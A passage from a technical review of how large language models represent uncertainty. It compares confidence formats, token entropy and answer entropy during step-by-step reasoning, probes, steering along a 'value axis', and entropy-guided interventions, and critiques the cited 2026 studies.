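Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the format in which models express confidence. They gave five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters the same factual and mathematical questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two.

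| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and choice to pass | −0.069 |
| Label and choice to pass | +0.247 |

The minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing had been set at 0.60. Some of the disagreement arose because the numerical ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. But the models chose not to answer 26.8% of the questions with these high ratings, so a high number often didn't reflect a willingness to answer. A direction that tracks the stated number may therefore not track confidence in general.

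Smaller changes in wording matter less. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the components that inflate stated confidence, then repeated the search with three other phrasings of the request. Between six and eight of the ten most important components stayed the same.

The five labels, converted to fixed probabilities, also had almost no correlation with the models' internal signal (rank correlation 0.086 across the test questions). That signal came from a probe for semantic entropy, not accuracy, so the result supports Miao and Ungar only indirectly. Ghosh and colleagues caution that, for factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases as a probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. Probes at the best layers did better than the classifier, so the hidden states held some information beyond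 the wording. A similar words-only baseline for the accuracy probe on MATH would show how much of its R² of 0.55 comes from recognising hard problems by their wording.

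## How do the quantities relate during step-by-step reasoning?

A model that writes out its reasoning may produce hundreds of tokens before its answer, each with its own token entropy. Token entropy can be high when the final answer is already settled, and it can stay low throughout a wrong line of reasoning. Researchers measure uncertainty about the answer by stopping the model partway, sampling many continuations and computing the entropy of the final answers, which is semantic entropy for a partly written solution.

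### A solution marked token by token

In this invented example, a coat costs £40, and its price falls by 10% and then rises by 10%. The final price is £39.60, because the rise is 10% of £36, but a model may add back the £4 and answer £40. Suppose it writes "Drops to 36, rises by 4, so 40". The table shows its uncertainty just before each token, leaving out punctuation.

| Next token | Token entropy (nats) | Entropy over final answers (nats) | Chance of the right answer | Choice at this token |
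|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | 1.39 | 0.69 | 50% | Four equally likely openings |
| to | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | None |
| 36 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | None |
| rises | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | Two equally likely wordings |
| by | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | None |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | £4 or £3.60 |
| so | 1.39 | 0.10 | 2% | Four equally likely connectives |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2% | £40 or, rarely, £39.60 |

Token entropy is the same at "rises" and "4", but only the choice at "4" affects the answer. Token entropy is zero at "36", where the answer is still uncertain, and high at "so", where the answer is nearly determined. At "40", token entropy and answer entropy are both low, but the answer is wrong. The eight token entropies add up to 4.26 nats, although answer entropy never exceeds 0.69 nats.

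### What high-entropy tokens decide

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a similar mathematical example. At a boundary between two thoughts, the model could use any of several connectives, but the entropy of the content that follows is only 0.08 nats. In the middle of a computation, the content entropy is 1.34 nats. The paper argues that token entropy mixes the choice of connective with the choice of content.

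The view that high-entropy tokens steer reasoning comes largely from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). The paper calls the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens" because reasoning often branches at them. Many are connectives such as "wait" and "thus". Training a model only on these tokens worked as well as training on all tokens, so they matter to reasoning as a group.

Most high-entropy tokens may affect only the wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely. Its method for finding the tokens that matter is to substitute one candidate for another, generate the rest of the solution and check whether the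 substitution made a difference.

Entropy over final answers isn't affected by differences in wording, but it doesn't reveal confident errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off the reasoning at several points and sampled eight answers at each. The entropy fell similarly across models and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that goes wrong without a visible error "silent divergence". They cut off failed solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?". The models then corrected about 15% of these solutions. Without the added doubt, they corrected almost none of the solutions that were cut off 90% of the way through. The experiment included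 only failed solutions, so it doesn't show how often the same doubt would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

When a model's reasoning text spontaneously expresses doubt about an earlier step, that doubt is a poor guide to error. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where text from four reasoning models questioned an earlier step although no mistake was visible. On average, the reasoning was wrong in only 24% of these cases.

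A model's uncertainty can influence later text before the model puts it into words, though they also argue that it can't. Later tokens attend to earlier hidden states, and in Gemma 3 27B, changing one such state changed the confidence rating that the model gave more than a hundred tokens later.

### Predicting the final answer from the middle

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether hidden states contain information about the answers a model might still reach. At each token of a solution by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they tried the most likely alternatives, sampled continuations from each and recorded the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is

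oₜ(answer) = Σ p(w | text so far) × (share of continuations after w that reach the answer)

where the sum runs over the alternative tokens w. Zur and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from the hidden state at the same position. They scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual distributions, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Divergence |
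|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

The Gemma probe is a good control because Gemma read the same text but did not write it, and it shows that most of the information was available from the text alone. The remaining gap between the Llama and Gemma probes may reflect something specific to Llama's future choices, but Llama is also the larger model and may represent the mathematics better. The results are averages over ten algebra problems, and the test tokens apparently came from the same solutions as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar outcome distributions, so this test is easier than predicting outcomes on a new problem.

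The second experiment tested whether the model is easier to steer while its answer is undecided. For each target answer, Zur and colleagues computed the difference in mean hidden states between 500 solutions that reached it and 500 that didn't. They added this vector to the hidden states from a chosen token onwards, sampled ten continuations and measured how much more often the model reached the target.

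In one problem, the right answer was a 3% profit, but the model answered a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. The outcome distribution shifted abruptly at the same token. Across positions in this solution, the correlation between steering success and the target answer's original probability was 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four problems was 0.64.

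The correlation that Zur and colleagues report suggests that it is hard to steer a model towards an answer it would rarely reach by itself. They conclude that steering works best when the model is uncertain, but the correlation shows this less directly, because a model that gives the target answer a probability of 0.99 is hardly uncertain. In the four problems studied, the model's most common answer came up in only 40–60% of samples, so the target's probability and the model's uncertainty probably fell together as the model settled on an answer. The study did not compare steering success with token entropy, so it is unclear whether entropy would have predicted success equally well.

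### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of whether the current approach is likely to succeed. They built this signal from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns so that the player discovered the rule at a chosen point.

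Jiang and colleagues gave these conversations to Qwen3-8B and used the first paragraph after the discovery. The value axis is the average hidden state after the token that satisfies the rule minus the average before it, across all conversations.

At layers 21 and 22, the axis distinguished the part of a paragraph before the discovery from the part after it, with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. Position could account for some of this, because the tokens after the discovery always come later in the paragraph. Splitting paragraphs that precede the discovery at similar places would be a useful control.

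Tests on AIME, a mathematics competition, are less open to this objection. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 455 problems, then answered many times whether it thought each solution was correct. Its hidden states' position along the axis just before it replied distinguished problems with mostly "yes" replies from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. Values along the axis were lower on average in solutions with words such as "Wait" or "Actually", and dropped just before these words appeared.

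Steering towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to predict that its answer would be correct. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, steering towards high value reduced the number of "yes" replies, so the vector didn't just make "yes" more likely. The evidence that steering affects backtracking is weaker, because the researchers detected backtracking by matching phrases from a list. A vector that made "Wait" less likely would reduce the number of matches even if the model corrected itself just as often.

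The axis is also linked less strongly to actual correctness than to stated confidence. On 225 programming problems, correct code had higher values on the axis than corrupted code. The clearest differences came from shuffling the lines and replacing variable names with single letters. Logical bugs were harder to distinguish, even though they make a program wrong and renaming variables does not. The axis may therefore partly reflect how orderly or familiar the code looks.

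Jiang and colleagues argue that token entropy measures what the model is about to write rather than whether its approach will succeed, but they did not compare token entropy with the value directly. "Wait" is a typical forking token, so token entropy may rise where the value drops. Comparing positions with the same token entropy would show whether the axis still predicts backtracking and stated confidence.

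### How uncertainty develops over a solution

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did compare several quantities at the same positions, but they computed them from output probabilities and gradients. One of their three measures is entropy. Another, p(1 − p), is highest when the chosen token has a probability of one half. The third is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty:

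epistemic measure = ‖∇p‖²

This is the squared length of the gradient of the probability p with respect to all the model's parameters. A large value means small changes to the parameters would change p considerably, which suggests that the training data did not determine p well.

Grünefeld and colleagues applied each measure to the next token and to the model's eventual answer, which they placed directly after the unfinished reasoning. They summarised each of the six series by its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, its slope, and how well a straight line fitted it. A logistic regression then used these 30 features to predict whether the answer was right. The table gives AUROCs on GSM8K for some of the measures alone and for all 30 features.

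| Model | Entropy, next token | Epistemic, next token | Entropy, answer | Epistemic, answer | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.634 | 0.587 | 0.758 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.613 | 0.568 | 0.786 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.657 | 0.636 | 0.727 |

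The epistemic measure for the next token did better than entropy for three of the five models. Combining all the features improved on the best single measure by 0.05 for the DeepSeek model but by less than 0.02 for the others, so the measures mostly contain the same information about errors. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the combined score was close to chance for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

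The features also reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens on GSM8K. This may not be very early in a solution, since figures in Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, imply that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to these problems average about 190 tokens.

Most kinds of uncertainty were higher in wrong solutions and fell less as the reasoning went on. *ERR+* (2026) also found sharper drops in token entropy in correct solutions. Length may explain some of this difference, since wrong answers often follow longer reasoning, and the same total drop spread over more tokens gives a shallower slope. In their abstract, Grünefeld and colleagues describe the decline as steeper and less linear in correct solutions, but in their discussion they associate a steeper and more linear decline with wrong ones. Their detailed results support the abstract on steepness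 for most measures. The decline was more linear in correct solutions for Llama-3.1-8B, but in wrong solutions for the reasoning models.

The epistemic measure for the final answer was an exception and was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are closer to the training data. A simpler explanation is possible, because for a single token

∇p = p × ∇ln p

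If p falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the gradient of ln p stays the same, the measure becomes 2,500 times smaller. A wrong answer that had a low probability for most of the reasoning could therefore have a low score even if the training data doesn't support it well. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal probabilities would test this.

### Is token entropy enough to guide an intervention?

Zhang and colleagues used token entropy both to choose where to intervene and to find a direction. They trained probes on the hidden states of instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with token entropy as the only label. The probes were small neural networks that map hidden states into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like structures. On held-out problems, the rank correlation between the probes' outputs and token entropy ranged from 0.38 to 0.75.

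When token entropy exceeded a threshold, the method changed the hidden state to lower the probe's reading, then recomputed the next token. It typically changed 1–3% of the tokens in a solution. The main version improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and dataset. In total, it corrected 88 wrong answers and made 63 correct ones wrong (p = 0.050).

This is weak evidence of a benefit. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the intervention using test results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the other two models, the method corrected 49 wrong answers but made 40 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On OlympiadBench, a harder problem set, the same settings lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 1.4 points.

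Further tests on this model suggest that the location of the edit matters, but the role of the direction remains unclear. The table shows the change in accuracy on 500 MATH problems for edits of about the same size.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Towards low entropy, at high-entropy tokens | +1.8 |
| Fixed difference in means, at high-entropy tokens | +1.8 |
| Towards high entropy, at high-entropy tokens | +0.4 |
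| Towards low entropy, at every token | −0.2 |
| Probe in ordinary space, at high-entropy tokens | −0.8 |

The probe in ordinary space predicted entropy at least as well as the hyperbolic one, yet using it lowered accuracy. A probe can therefore predict token entropy well without providing a helpful direction. In most of the problems the method corrected, the first changed token was only a choice of wording. Some corrections may have occurred because any small change at such a point can lead to a different solution. Testing random changes of the same size at high-entropy tokens would show how often this happens.

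### One quantity or two in the same hidden states

None of the four main studies tests whether the same hidden states represent two quantities separately.

| Study | Measured from hidden states | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | Distribution of final answers | The same prediction from another model's hidden states |
| Jiang and colleagues | Value axis | Stated confidence, backtracking and code quality in the text |
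| Grünefeld and colleagues | None | Six output and gradient measures, and correctness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token entropy | Accuracy after intervention |

Steering along the value axis comes closest to showing how the quantities relate during reasoning, because it changes both stated confidence and backtracking, but this shows only that one direction affects two behaviours. Miao and Ungar use a prompt for joint solving and rating, but their hidden states come from before the solution begins, so they don't show how the quantities relate during reasoning.

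A direct test would use pairs of positions like "rises" and "4" in the coat example, where token entropy is equal but only one choice affects the answer. Researchers could sample continuations to find such pairs, then train a probe on the hidden states to predict the entropy over final answers. If the probe worked on new problems, the hidden states would contain information about the answer's uncertainty beyond token entropy. Asking the model for a confidence rating at the same positions would show whether its stated confidence follows uncertainty about the answer or about the next word.
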